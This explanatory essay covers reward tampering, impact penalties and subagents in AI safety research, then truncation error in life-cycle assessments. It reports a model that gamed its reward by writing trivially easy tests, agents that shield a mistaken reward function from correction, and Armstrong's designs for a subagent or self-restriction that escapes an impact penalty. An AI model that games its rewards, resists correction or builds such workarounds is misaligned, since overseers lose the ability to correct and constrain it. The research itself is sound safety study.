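*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a model made a permitted choice of this kind. A language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned reward for writing valid, correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem well, and earned more reward the more of those tests its program passed. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct tests that were very easy to satisfy, for example by giving them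 all the same answer. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The model had used its legitimate control over the tests to leave the hard parts of the problem out of the count, without editing any scoring code or breaking any rule about tests.

The remedy in that experiment was to train each step only on its own reward, so that the test-writing step got no credit for later passes. This removes the incentive to choose easy tests to raise the later score, and the resulting programs did better on the thorough tests. The method does not stop the model from cheating within a single step, for instance by writing a program that lists the expected answers. The model also still has an incentive to influence whoever judges the step.

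### Judging the future by the current boundary

A designer can stop an agent's decisions from changing the boundary, or stop changes to the boundary from affecting the agent's score. Locking the file that contains the timer and forbidding a firm to change its consolidation approach are examples of the first method. Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation or encryption to keep working as agents become more capable. They concentrate on the second method, designing agents that would gain nothing by changing their reward function.

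One method is current-reward-function optimization, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that rewrite their own code. The agent first predicts what would happen under each plan. It then scores those futures with the reward function it has now, even for times by which the function would have changed. It takes the first action of the best plan, and repeats the process at the next step. An ordinary agent at time $k$ maximizes the left-hand sum, while this agent maximizes the one on the right:

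$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \quad \longrightarrow \quad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_k),$$

where $S_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) notes that this is easiest to build when the agent knows its reward function and has a model with which to simulate the future.

For the delivery firm, this would mean judging next year's emissions by this year's boundary. Switching to financial control would then leave the count at 100 tonnes, so the firm would have no reason to switch. Hiring the contractor would still bring the count down to 50, because the contractor's emissions fall outside the current boundary.

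The agent's objective may also change between steps, so its later actions may undo its earlier ones. Everitt and colleagues consider two ways of planning for this. An agent can take into account that its future self will pursue the new objective, or it can plan as if it would keep pursuing the current one. The choice matters a lot on the grid, as the rewards per step for one diamond and two rocks show.

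| Agent | Effect on the reward function | Gathers | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Sets both parameters to +1 | Rocks and diamond | 3 | −1 |
| Judges by current function and plans for its change | Avoids the user and the squares that flip parameters | Rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Judges by current function and ignores its change | Passes the user and gets corrected | Diamond | 1 | 1 |

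The agent that plans for changes to its reward function protects a mistaken function from the person trying to correct it. A firm built this way would oppose counting its contractors' vans, because its future managers would then divert money to those vans from reducing the emissions it counts now. The agent that ignores such changes doesn't resist correction, but it also doesn't protect the function from accidental changes. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two depends on whether protecting the function or letting the user change it matters more.

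Even the agent that ignores changes to its reward function can have an incentive to influence that function unless certain assumptions hold. One assumption is that the function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. A company's emissions boundary is not private, because lenders and customers see the published total and may respond to it. A company could therefore want a narrower boundary even if its managers' bonuses were still calculated using the old one.

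Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, turned the idea into a practical training method. When their agent receives an unexpected reward, it simulates two short periods of further training, one with the new experience and one without it. It scores both resulting policies with its current estimate of value, and learns from the experience only if including it doesn't lower the score. In their version of rocks and diamonds, a switch raises the reward for each rock from −1 to +10. Ordinary training led to reward hacking, but the agent trained with their method did about as well as one trained on the true reward, both in this task and in six other simulated tasks.

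The filter needs initial data that contain no hacking. When the researchers varied the amount of initial training in one task, an agent with none did no better than an ordinary agent. The filter also fails if the agent's current estimate already assigns a high value to the wrong thing. Opryshko and colleagues mention a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to collect boosts repeatedly instead of following the track. If the agent has already learned to value boosts, the filter will let it keep collecting them.

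A simpler version, which froze the initial reward model and removed the filter, matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. It failed badly where the frozen model contained errors. Freezing an accounting boundary should carry a similar risk, since it keeps any mistakes the designer made when setting the boundary.

### Ignoring effects that run through the boundary

A more general method lets the designer choose which causal routes the agent may use. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, apply it to parts of the world they call delicate, where a good reward is hard to specify and deliberate influence can easily do harm. Their main example is people's preferences. Accounting boundaries also seem to qualify, because experts disagree about where to draw them and an interested party can often shift them.

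The designer first picks a default action or policy, and estimates what would happen to the delicate part under it. The agent then calculates the score of each possible action as if the delicate part followed that estimate, whatever the action would really do to it. Everything else responds to the action as usual. If $a$ is the action, $\bar a$ the default and $Z$ the delicate part, the agent maximizes

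$$\mathcal{U}(a, Z_{\bar a}) \quad \text{instead of} \quad \mathcal{U}(a, Z_a).$$

In a small example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short way. If the person's position is treated as the delicate part and the default leaves the person on the path, the short way looks blocked whatever the agent does, so the agent goes the long way. This agent still takes the short way if the person falls in by accident.

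A delivery firm with this kind of objective would calculate its emissions under every plan using the boundary that would apply if it left its reporting policy alone. It would gain nothing by switching to financial control, just as when it judged the future by the current boundary. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt treat current-reward-function optimization as the special case in which the delicate part stays at its present value. Relocation would still be attractive unless the designer also treated the choice of who operates the vans as delicate. But then the firm would get no credit for taking work back from a contractor with dirty vans.

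The calculation also needs a good estimate of something that didn't happen. Beyond a single step, experiments alone generally cannot isolate the effect along one path, so the designer has to rely on a simulator or further assumptions.

### Drift without an incentive

An agent with no incentive to influence something may still influence it by accident. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested their method for removing such incentives on a simulated recommendation system with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users became more interested in whatever they saw. Removing the incentive to shape users' preferences made those preferences drift more slowly, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The method makes an agent safe only if the thing it has no incentive to influence is stable, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm.

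Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, raise a related difficulty with a mobile game that matches new players against stronger opponents. If the opponent wins with a flashy and expensive sword, the new player may conclude that the sword is better than a cheaper one and buy it, although the two are equally good. Even if the designer tells the matching program to ignore its effect on how players rank the items, the program can still behave as if it were manipulating the rankings on purpose. This can happen because a match also teaches players about the game, and what they learn may be correlated with their rankings. In a reply, the researchers who developed the theory agreed that an agent can still affect a variable as a side effect when it has no control incentive on that variable.

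An accounting boundary could drift in the same way. Suppose a monitoring tool measures the running time of every program in certain folders, and a coding agent has no incentive to influence the list of folders. The agent may still reorganize the project for good reasons and leave a slow program in a folder that the tool doesn't check. It can then move more slow work into that folder, like the agent that takes the short way once the person is in the river. Checking the agent's motives would reveal nothing wrong with the original change, so someone has to check the list itself.

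### When the boundary ought to change

Designers often have good reason to change a boundary, for example when they discover that an agent has been moving work outside it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study the same difficulty with people whose preferences change. In one example, an AI system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The system loses 100 points at first because Bob would object, but afterwards he would value each further conspiracy at 100 points. If the system scores each step by Bob's preferences at the time, it will convert him whenever it looks more than two steps ahead. If it scores everything by his initial preferences, it leaves him alone. But if Bob already believes in conspiracies when the system meets him, scoring by his initial preferences makes the system keep him that way.

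Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing which preferences count. Each either rewards some undesirable influence or is so cautious that the system often does nothing. They also find that the influence can look welcome when the same mathematics is used to describe a different situation. Boundary changes seem to have the same problem. An honest firm and a dishonest one that make the same switch to financial control can have identical diagrams, so telling them apart requires information from outside the model, such as who proposed the change and why.

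Everitt and colleagues suggest scoring an agent by the reward function that would have resulted if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. The agent can then anticipate corrections without gaining from manipulating them. For the delivery firm, that reward function would use the boundary its auditors would have drawn if the firm had carried on as before. The weakness is that the agent may ignore a correction that would not have happened under the safe policy. If the auditors decide to count contractors' vans because the firm has started hiring contractors, the firm's objective would not include that correction, because the firm's own behaviour prompted it.

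Research on shutting agents down offers another possibility. *Human Control* (2023) describes causal indifference, in which an agent prepares for a possible shutdown instruction without trying to make the instruction more or less likely. The agent plans for a weighted mixture of worlds with and without the instruction, and its actions cannot change the weights.

The delivery firm could prepare for a wider boundary in the same way. Better routes and fuller vans leave it with 70 counted tonnes whether or not the boundary includes contractors. Hiring the contractor leaves it with 50 tonnes under the narrow boundary and 110 under the wide one. If the wide boundary has weight $q$, the expected count with the contractor is $50 + 60q$, which is more than 70 when $q$ is above one third. In that case, the firm would choose abatement while the narrow boundary was still in force, and it would gain nothing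 by lobbying to keep that boundary. If $q$ is below one third, the firm would still hire the contractor.

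## How a second agent can escape a penalty on the first

A designer who cannot list everything an objective leaves out can still add an *impact penalty*, which lowers the agent's score when the agent changes the world, or its own power over the world, too much. The robot in the attribute model depleted every attribute its proxy omitted because doing so did not lower its score. An impact penalty would lower the score for that damage even if the designer never named the attributes.

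An impact penalty also has an accounting boundary. If the penalty covers only what the agent itself could do, the agent may be able to avoid it by building a subagent to do the work, much as a company can outsource a polluting activity. In 2020, Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, showed how this could happen using a small grid with two robots.

### What a penalty compares

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) divides an impact penalty into a baseline state and a measure of how far the world has moved from it. The simplest baseline is the starting state, but it penalizes the agent for changes that others cause. In one of the paper's examples, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the world can't return to its starting state, so the agent has a reason to take the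 dish off the belt.

The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent isn't penalized for letting it happen. But if the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that would have fallen off the belt, it may collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to avoid a penalty, because the vase breaks in the baseline.

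The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. After the rescue, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

For the measure of change, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation. The designer picks some auxiliary rewards, which are goals the agent has no instructions to pursue. The penalty for an action is the amount by which it changes how well the agent could pursue them:

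$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \left| Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing) \right|.$$

Here $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the total auxiliary reward $R_i$ the agent could expect if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued $R_i$ as well as possible. The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing, so this formula uses the stepwise baseline.

The idea is that breaking expensive equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designer should have specified. In the paper's small simulated worlds, as few as five randomly generated auxiliary rewards were enough to prevent a side effect. The penalty also counts gains in ability, since an agent that became better at avoiding shutdown would be harder to correct.

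### Two buttons and a spare robot

In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020), an agent A earns a reward of 1 the first time any robot steps on a blue button. Each turn of delay multiplies the reward by a discount factor $\gamma < 1$. The penalty uses only one auxiliary reward, $R$, which pays 1 the first time any robot steps on a red button elsewhere on the grid. The red button represents a source of power that the designer wants A to avoid.

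If A is $d(s)$ turns from the red button, the best way for it to pursue $R$ is to walk straight there, so its ability to obtain $R$ is

$$V_R^A(s) = \gamma^{d(s)}.$$

A starts eight turns away. Armstrong first considers a penalty that counts only gains in ability and uses the inaction baseline. Nothing moves in this world unless a robot moves it, so the baseline is always the starting state and the penalty at time $t$ is

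$$D_t = \max\left(0,\ V_R^A(s_t) - \gamma^8\right).$$

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.95. A's ability in the baseline is then 0.66. If A stands one square from the red button, its ability is 0.95, and its penalty for that turn is the difference, 0.29, multiplied by the weight the designer chose.

The short corridor to the blue button passes close to the red one. A winding corridor stays at least eight squares from the red button but takes 28 turns. With a heavy penalty, A takes the winding corridor, as intended, and earns $0.95^{28}$, or about 0.24.

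The parts of a second robot lie next to A. A can assemble them into a subagent, SA, that walks down the short corridor and reaches the blue button in nine turns. If the assembly takes five turns, the reward is $0.95^{14}$, or about 0.49, and A incurs no penalty. Building SA is worthwhile if the assembly takes fewer than 19 turns.

When SA passes one square from the red button, it could step on the button in one turn. A is still at its starting square, eight turns away, and the formula contains only A's ability. This is relocation, in which the risky walk moves to a robot outside the penalty's unchanged boundary.

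A also has to avoid a penalty while it builds SA. It assembles SA's body without legs, installs a program that is hard to change, and attaches the legs last. The program makes SA wait until A is clearly not pursuing $R$. $V_R^A$ describes what would happen if A did pursue $R$. SA would keep waiting in that case, so completing it leaves $V_R^A$ unchanged.

The stepwise baseline is even easier to escape. If A does nothing, the actual and baseline states are identical, so the penalty is zero. Once SA exists, A can therefore avoid the penalty forever by doing nothing, whatever SA does. Only building SA could incur a penalty, and A can avoid that by programming SA to wait for its first two turns. A's fastest route to the red button is then still to walk there, so no step of the construction changes A's ability to reach it.

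### Why A gives up control

Under the inaction baseline, SA can take the short corridor without incurring the penalty only if A gives up control of SA. Suppose SA stands just above the red button and would obey if A shouted "go south". Shouting would then be A's best way to obtain $R$, so A's ability would jump to $\gamma$ and the penalty would apply. An obedient SA would therefore have to take the winding corridor, as A would.

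The same holds for the delivery firm if it counts emissions by operational control. The firm still counts vans that it runs under someone else's name, but not those of an independent contractor. A test of who controls SA would therefore miss a subagent that A doesn't control, which is the kind A has most reason to build.

An independent SA still faces some restrictions under this baseline. Armstrong moves the red button into the short corridor, seven turns from A, so that any robot going that way has to step on it. If SA set off down the corridor, A could obtain $R$ just by waiting. With $\gamma$ at 0.95, A's ability would rise from 0.70 towards 1 as SA approached the button, and A would be penalised for the increase, so SA has to take the longer route.

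A small change to the auxiliary reward makes the short corridor usable again. Suppose $R$ is given only if a robot stays on the red button for an odd number of turns. SA can cross the button by pausing there for one extra turn, because its program never lets it stay for an odd number. A can't do the same without a penalty, because the formula assumes that A would stay on the button for whatever number of turns gives the reward. Armstrong concludes that the penalty forbids A from having the power to obtain $R$, but forbids SA only from obtaining it.

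### Penalties for losing power

A penalty on lost ability is harder to escape under the inaction baseline. In Armstrong's example, A starts 15 turns from the red button and has to give its only pair of legs to SA. If SA is independent and stays away from the button, A can no longer get the button pressed, so A's ability falls from $\gamma^{15}$ to zero. A's ability also falls to zero if SA presses the button, because that uses up the reward.

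A can avoid this penalty by keeping SA obedient. As long as A could order SA to the red button in time, A's ability is intact, even if it sends SA to the blue button instead. This still achieves the penalty's purpose, which is to preserve that ability.

Attainable utility preservation penalizes both gains and losses in A's ability, so A needs a subagent, SA, that it controls just enough to keep that ability at the baseline. If A's baseline ability to press the red button is $\gamma^8$, SA has to stay ready to press it on A's command and always take eight turns to do it. Armstrong compares this to someone who keeps little cash but carries a bank card.

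Some penalties measure the state of the world instead of any agent's abilities. A 2017 proposal by Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein would require the AI to leave billions of facts about the world roughly as they would otherwise have been. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) gives the air pressure in Dhaka as an example. Under the inaction baseline, such a penalty is the same whichever robot changed the air pressure.

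| What the penalty measures | Can a subagent neutralize it under the stepwise baseline? | Under the inaction baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the state of the world | Yes | No |
| Losses in A's ability | Yes | No |
| Gains in A's ability | Yes | Mostly |

Relative reachability, the measure proposed by Krakovna and colleagues, adds up how much harder it has become for the agent to reach each possible state and ignores any gains. Armstrong therefore thinks that subagents undermine attainable utility preservation much more than they undermine relative reachability. Naiff and Goel, however, argue that a powerful enough agent could do great damage and still keep its ability to reach other states, so a subagent that lets the agent gain power indirectly weakens relative reachability.

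### Beyond the grid

A grid with one red button is a very small example, and a real penalty might use many auxiliary rewards. Armstrong's companion post *In theory* gives a more general construction for the stepwise baseline. It assumes that A can build SA in a single action, that SA can see which policy A is following, and that SA can dismantle itself. SA is programmed to do so if A starts to pursue any auxiliary reward on the next turn, and otherwise to do as it likes. The penalty depends only on what would happen if A pursued those rewards, and in each such case SA would vanish. A's penalty for building SA is therefore no greater than its penalty for doing nothing.

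The weakest assumption, as Armstrong concedes, is that A can build the subagent in a single action. A real subagent would take many steps to build, and any of them might change A's abilities. For complex worlds, he expects that a very intelligent agent would find a way around this. He adds that the penalty doesn't need to be exactly zero. Almost anything useful that A does will incur some penalty, so the subagent only needs to incur a smaller one than the alternatives. A subagent that can finely adjust A's abilities might even be the option with the smallest penalty, in which case the penalty would encourage A to build one.

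A can also escape the penalty without building a second robot. According to Armstrong, the problem arises because the penalty depends on what A could do in future, so A can lower it "by adding restrictions to its own future actions". In the first grid, A could disable its ability to turn while walking. It could then take the short corridor past the red button, because it would be unable to turn and step onto the button.

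This simple version works only against a penalty on gains. If the penalty also covered losses, A would be penalized for putting the red button out of reach, so it would need a subtler restriction, such as a delay that always kept the button eight turns away.

### The rolling boulder

The designer could include SA's abilities in the penalty, but would first have to specify what counts as a subagent and what it could do. For example, SA can step south onto the red button from the square above it, and A might have programmed SA to do so.

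Armstrong shows the difficulty by replacing SA with a boulder that A sets rolling down the short corridor, where it presses the blue button at the end. It makes little sense to ask how well the boulder could pursue $R$, because its momentum determines where it goes. But SA's program also determines where SA goes, and the program runs on a machine that obeys the same laws of physics. A designer who considers "SA could have gone south" meaningful, but not "the boulder could have gone south", needs a rule that separates them. A rule that covers only things that make choices would miss the boulder and any robot simple enough to resemble one.

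Naiff and Goel note that A could also persuade a human to do the work. Although humans make choices, a designer can't simply add their abilities to the penalty. One commenter on Armstrong's post considered dropping the comparison with inaction and penalizing the achievement of $R$ outright, but warned that this would give A a reason to stop people from becoming too good at $R$. In the commenter's view, the formula fails because it doesn't distinguish humans from subagents.

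The same commenter asked who is responsible if Carl, the son of Alice and Bob, breaks a vase. The answer depends partly on Carl's age, and people have developed complicated rules for such cases. The commenter expected that a robust penalty would also need detailed knowledge of its surroundings. Another participant replied that responsibility was a distraction and that simple measures already worked in complex environments. That reply doesn't answer the boulder problem, since a measure can work well in a complex environment where no agent has tried to build a subagent.

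### The dispute over rollouts

The most substantial reply to Armstrong avoids defining a subagent. Turner and colleagues had already found, using an off-switch example, that comparing single steps misses delayed effects. In their example, the agent shuts down unless it disables the switch within two steps, and an auxiliary reward gives 1 for every step the agent stays on. If the agent does nothing for one step, it can still disable the switch on the next, so the penalty for disabling it immediately is only 1. A comparison with actual shutdown would give a penalty of $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250 at their discount factor of 0.996.

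An *inaction rollout* corrects for this by comparing the future in which the agent acts and then does nothing for $k$ steps with the future in which it does nothing for $k+1$ steps. A commenter on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, another of Armstrong's posts, argued that a subagent is just another delayed effect. In the simulated future, A would build SA and then do nothing, and whatever SA did there would show up in the comparison.

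On this view, SA escaped the penalty in an earlier version of the grid only because it never pressed the red button and the auxiliary reward required A itself to press it. A designer could choose rewards that SA would be bound to trigger, such as one for reaching any state other than the one before A built SA.

Armstrong replied that this would require a general way to identify subagents, which he called "a very tricky unsolved problem" and suspected had no solution. The commenter answered that the designer only needs to recognize the starting state, not tell the other states apart. The commenter seems right, since a rollout would register a rolling boulder as easily as a robot.

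Armstrong's stronger reply is that a penalty for building SA deters A only if it is larger than the penalty for doing the job another way. A is not penalized after SA is complete, while an agent that does the job itself may be penalized at every step. The commenter acknowledged one such case, a car on a winding road. Doing nothing at any bend would mean a crash, so each turn of the wheel looks like a large impact, and the driver is penalized at every bend. Letting a subagent steer would avoid the repeated penalties.

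Both sides agreed that, with rollouts, the stepwise baseline behaves like an inaction baseline from the moment A builds SA, so SA is no longer free to do anything it likes. But the limit on A's power has become a limit on SA's actions. In the earlier version of the grid, which included teleportation, SA could not press the red button but could still learn to teleport, which was the power the designer had wanted to prevent.

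The rollout also has to simulate inaction. If A follows some other policy in the rollout, SA can tell the simulated future from the real one, where A does nothing. Armstrong describes a program that protects A's abilities as long as A follows the simulated policy and removes all restrictions as soon as A deviates from it.

### Attempts at a solution

Soon after Armstrong's post, Turner suggested fixing the problem by using A's own reward as the auxiliary reward. SA could then hold down A's measured ability only by making A worse at its actual goal. Armstrong answered that A could still time the construction so that finishing SA and pausing for a turn had the same expected reward. If A finishes on time, SA holds A back for one turn and then pursues the goal, and if A finishes a turn late, SA starts pursuing it at once. The penalty for building SA is zero in either case, and afterwards A does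 nothing. Turner accepted that his improvements hadn't solved the problem, though he didn't think it ruled out the approach.

The choice of baseline is also unsettled. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) argues that designers need new rollout policies to account properly for delayed effects. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna called the choice of baseline an open question and said she no longer favoured the stepwise baseline, for a reason unrelated to subagents. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it again, but the stepwise baseline treats the open door as normal and penalizes closing it. The plain inaction baseline avoids this fault but becomes less relevant the longer the agent has been acting.

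*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) instead regulates the subagents directly. The agent has five goals in strict order of priority: deferring to humans, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing its task. Creating a subagent is an explicit action called "spawn", and every subagent inherits all five goals. Nayebi proves that if the agent learns these goals accurately enough and plans well enough, the probability of a safety failure stays below a calculable limit. In Armstrong's grid, SA would then incur its own impact penalty for walking past the red button.

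This works for subagents that the designer can recognize, but a boulder or a persuaded human does not result from a "spawn" action and would not inherit anything. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary modified agent will ever misbehave, because it could also decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop running, which is known to be impossible. Checking an agent's behaviour over a limited number of steps is feasible, however.

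A 2026 version of Nayebi's paper measures impact against the stepwise inaction baseline, which Armstrong found easiest to escape, so its guarantees depend heavily on the rule that subagents inherit the goals. None of these proposals includes a way to recognize every person, program or object through which an agent might act, so Armstrong's problem remains open.

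## How much life-cycle assessments leave out

Someone has to trace the work that an agent passes to others before a designer can count it. Life-cycle assessors struggle to trace supply chains even when nobody is hiding anything, and they have tried for decades to estimate how much they miss. They call the missing share *truncation error* because the assessment's boundary cuts off part of the supply chain. Published estimates range from a few percent of the total to well over half, largely because researchers compared different things.

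### Following a supply chain

Most assessors use process-based LCA. They start from the functional unit, say one litre of packaged milk, and list what the last process, the dairy, takes in and emits. The dairy takes in raw milk, cartons, electricity and cleaning fluid, each of which comes from another process with its own inputs and emissions. The dairy is tier zero, its direct suppliers are tier one, and their suppliers are tier two. The assessor scales every process to the amount that one litre requires and adds up the emissions.

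The lists of inputs never end, because the carton mill uses electricity, the power station uses steel, and the steelworks uses electricity again. Norris (2000), in *Life Cycle Emissions Distributions within the Economy*, counted the inputs in a model of the US economy with 475 industries and found that the median industry had 375. Following that many inputs through six tiers would take $375^6$ entries, or more than 2.7 quadrillion, although many of them would be for the same few steel mills. *All LCA models are wrong. Are some of them useful?* (2026) points out that even with perfect measurements, an exhaustive inventory would have an unmanageable number of flows.

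An assessor can handle a loop such as the one between steel and electricity by writing the processes as simultaneous equations, whose solution accounts for every pass around the loop. The real obstacle is that the equations contain only the processes somebody has put into the database, and solving them cannot add what is missing. According to *Materials and energy flows in industry and ecosystem networks* (Suh, 2004), most process-based studies deliberately leave out overheads such as head offices, marketing and company cars.

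### All the tiers at once

Economists have a way to cover every tier. National statistical offices publish input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other industry in a year. Dividing each purchase by the buyer's output gives a matrix $A$. Its entry $a_{ij}$ is the value of industry $i$'s product that industry $j$ needs for one euro of its own output. If $y$ is what final customers buy, total output $x$ has to cover both those purchases and everything that industries use up along the way, so $x = Ax + y$. Solving for $x$ gives

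$$x = (I-A)^{-1}y = y + Ay + A^2y + A^3y + \dots$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The first term is the product itself, $Ay$ is the output of its direct suppliers, $A^2y$ is the output of their suppliers, and so on through the tiers. Multiplying each industry's output by its emissions per euro turns the sum into a carbon footprint.

With a single industry, $A$ is just a number. Suppose it is 0.5, so that each euro of output uses up 50 cents' worth of the same product. A customer who buys one euro's worth sets off production of

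$$1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.5} = 2.$$

An assessor who stops after one upstream tier counts 1.5 of the 2, or 75 percent. A second tier brings this to 87.5 percent and a third to about 94 percent. In general, stopping after $n$ upstream tiers misses a share $A^{n+1}$ of the total. If each euro of output needed 80 cents of inputs instead of 50, stopping after one tier would miss 64 percent, and stopping after five would still miss about a quarter.

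In a real economy, how much an assessment leaves out also depends on where in the supply chain the pollution occurs. A power station burns most of the fuel in its footprint itself, so an assessment that covers only the first few steps of the chain captures nearly everything. An accountant burns almost no fuel, so most of the footprint comes from further up the chain. Lenzen, in *Uncertainty in IO-based LCI*, found this pattern in Australian energy data. For electricity generation, counting about 100 direct suppliers gave an acceptably complete figure. For the other products he plotted, counting even 10,000 second-tier inputs left out more than a fifth of the energy.

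### Cut-off criteria

Assessors usually follow the large inputs and drop the small ones, using a rule called a cut-off criterion, rather than stopping at a fixed tier. ISO's rules for life-cycle inventories, which Suh quotes, allow an assessor to ignore inputs and outputs that "will not significantly change the overall conclusions". They give three criteria for judging an input: mass, energy, and environmental relevance or significance. The rules warn against using mass alone and require the assessor to state and justify each omission.

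Mass and energy are popular cut-off criteria because an assessor can often read them off a parts list or a meter. But a gram of catalyst can do more damage than a kilogram of gravel, and services such as consulting have no mass at all. Environmental significance is the criterion that matters, but applying it is circular. To show that an input's emissions are small enough to ignore, the assessor has to know roughly how large they are, which is the work the cut-off was meant to save. Suh, Lenzen and colleagues (2004) note in *System boundary selection for life cycle inventories using hybrid approaches* that assessors have often never examined the processes they exclude, so they cannot guarantee that those processes are negligible. Under ISO's iterative procedure, the assessor draws a first boundary, tests the results and adds whatever proves significant, but can only test inputs that someone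 has already thought of.

A threshold applied to each input separately can also leave out a large share of the total. In *Task 2. Cut-off rules*, a university exercise by Albo Sánchez, Domínguez Ramos and colleagues, students assess a steel widget and exclude any input that contributes less than 1 percent of the mass or energy of the inputs at the manufacturing stage. Under such a rule, fifty inputs of 0.9 percent each could all be excluded, though together they make up 45 percent of the total. The result also depends on how finely the inputs are divided. An input of 5 percent has to be counted, but if the same material is listed as six items of 0.83 percent each, the assessor can leave out all six. A company could arrange this by splitting an order among suppliers, but it could also happen unintentionally if the purchasing department uses detailed invoices.

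Limiting the sum of everything excluded removes both problems. If exclusions may not exceed 5 percent in total, only five of the fifty small inputs can be left out, and splitting an input into six parts doesn't change how much of the allowance it uses. *Cut-off criteria* (Inaba, 2026) reports that refinements of the ISO approach now emphasize cumulative contributions, and that databases increasingly offer proxy data, so an assessor can enter a rough figure for an input instead of leaving it out.

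A cumulative limit still leaks if assessors apply it one process at a time. Take the industry that needs 80 cents of inputs for each euro of output, so that the true total is 5. Suppose every firm's assessor may drop inputs responsible for 5 percent of that total, or 0.25. Each euro of inputs carries a footprint of 5, so the assessor can drop 5 cents' worth and keep 75. But the suppliers' assessors have done the same, and so have their suppliers' assessors. The calculated total is

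$$\frac{1}{1-0.75} = 4,$$

which is 80 percent of the true figure, although nobody dropped more than 5 percent.

Norris found a similar loss in his model of the US economy. For each industry, he kept only the inputs needed to capture 95 percent of its carbon dioxide, assuming that the assessments of those inputs were complete. When he trimmed every industry this way, the median product retained 77 percent of its emissions. With a 90 percent rule, it retained about 65 percent, and only a tenth of the emissions in the fourth tier remained. Norris could rank the inputs correctly because he had the full model. A real assessor has to guess which inputs are small and would probably do worse.

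### The estimates

Lenzen estimates that truncation error is "in the order of 50%" but varies widely between products. He treated an input-output model as complete and calculated what an assessor would miss by stopping partway up the supply chain. For second-tier analyses, which cover about 10,000 input chains, he found errors of roughly 20 to 50 percent.

The 2004 paper by Suh, Lenzen and colleagues, which Suh reprinted in his thesis, reports the same kind of calculation for 135 Australian industries. In 31 percent of them, leaving out the third tier and everything beyond it missed more than half of the energy. The paper acknowledges that stopping at two tiers is a strong assumption, because assessors do follow some inputs further. It also cites a study that used input-output data to fill the gaps in a detailed assessment of linoleum flooring, which covered 174 processes. The added data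 raised the estimates of most environmental impacts by about 20 percent, and of toxic effects on land by 75 percent.

*Hybridization of complete PLCA and MRIO databases* (Agez, Wood and colleagues, 2020) corrected an entire process database instead of a hypothetical assessment. It used a global input-output table to add inputs that appeared to be missing from ecoinvent, a commercial database from which many assessors draw their background data. The climate impact of the median process rose by 7 percent, and the average rise was 14 percent. *Correcting remaining truncations in hybrid life cycle assessment database compilation* (Agez, Muller and colleagues, 2022) added missing capital goods, such as factories and machines, and a wider range of pollutants. The corrections then ranged from a few percent to a threefold increase, depending on the process and the type of impact.

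| Source | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lenzen | Input-output model of Australia, stopped after the second tier | 20–50% of energy missed |
| Suh | The same kind of stop, for 135 Australian industries | More than 50% missed in 31% of industries |
| Norris | US model, each industry trimmed to 95% of its carbon dioxide | 23% missed (median) |
| Agez and colleagues (2020) | Process database before and after correction | Climate impact up 7% (median) |
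| Agez and colleagues (2022) | The same database with further corrections | Median rises of 6–50% for ten of thirteen impact types, and 202% for land use |

The last two rows use a different denominator from the others. A correction is a percentage of the old, incomplete figure, whereas truncation error is a percentage of the full total. If a correction raises a figure by a fraction $r$, the old figure left out $r/(1+r)$ of the new one. A rise of 14 percent means 12 percent was missing, and a tripling means two thirds was missing.

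Most of the remaining disagreement comes from differences in method. Lenzen estimated what an assessor would miss by stopping at a certain distance along the supply chain, while Agez and colleagues estimated how much they could add to a database that already follows many chains a long way. They also added only what a semi-automatic procedure could readily identify, and expected later work to find more. *A Unifying Theory of Hybrid Life-Cycle Assessment* (Weinold and Majeau-Bettez, 2025) lists other estimates for whole databases, including one of 21 to 32 percent and one that averages 50 percent, and describes the true value as inaccessible. So every estimate of truncation error depends on a model of the complete system, and none compares an assessment with a measured total for the same product.

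Ward, Wenz and colleagues (2018), in *Truncation Error Estimates in Process Life Cycle Assessment Using Input‐Output Analysis*, applied several methods to the same data and found that the choice of method changed the estimates significantly. Stricter cut-off criteria had only a limited effect on the error, probably because they make an assessor keep more of the listed inputs but do nothing about inputs that were never listed. In the conference abstract *Many a mickle makes a muckle*, Ward, Minx and colleagues report that neglecting certain sectors of the US economy can by itself cause an error of up to 20 percent.

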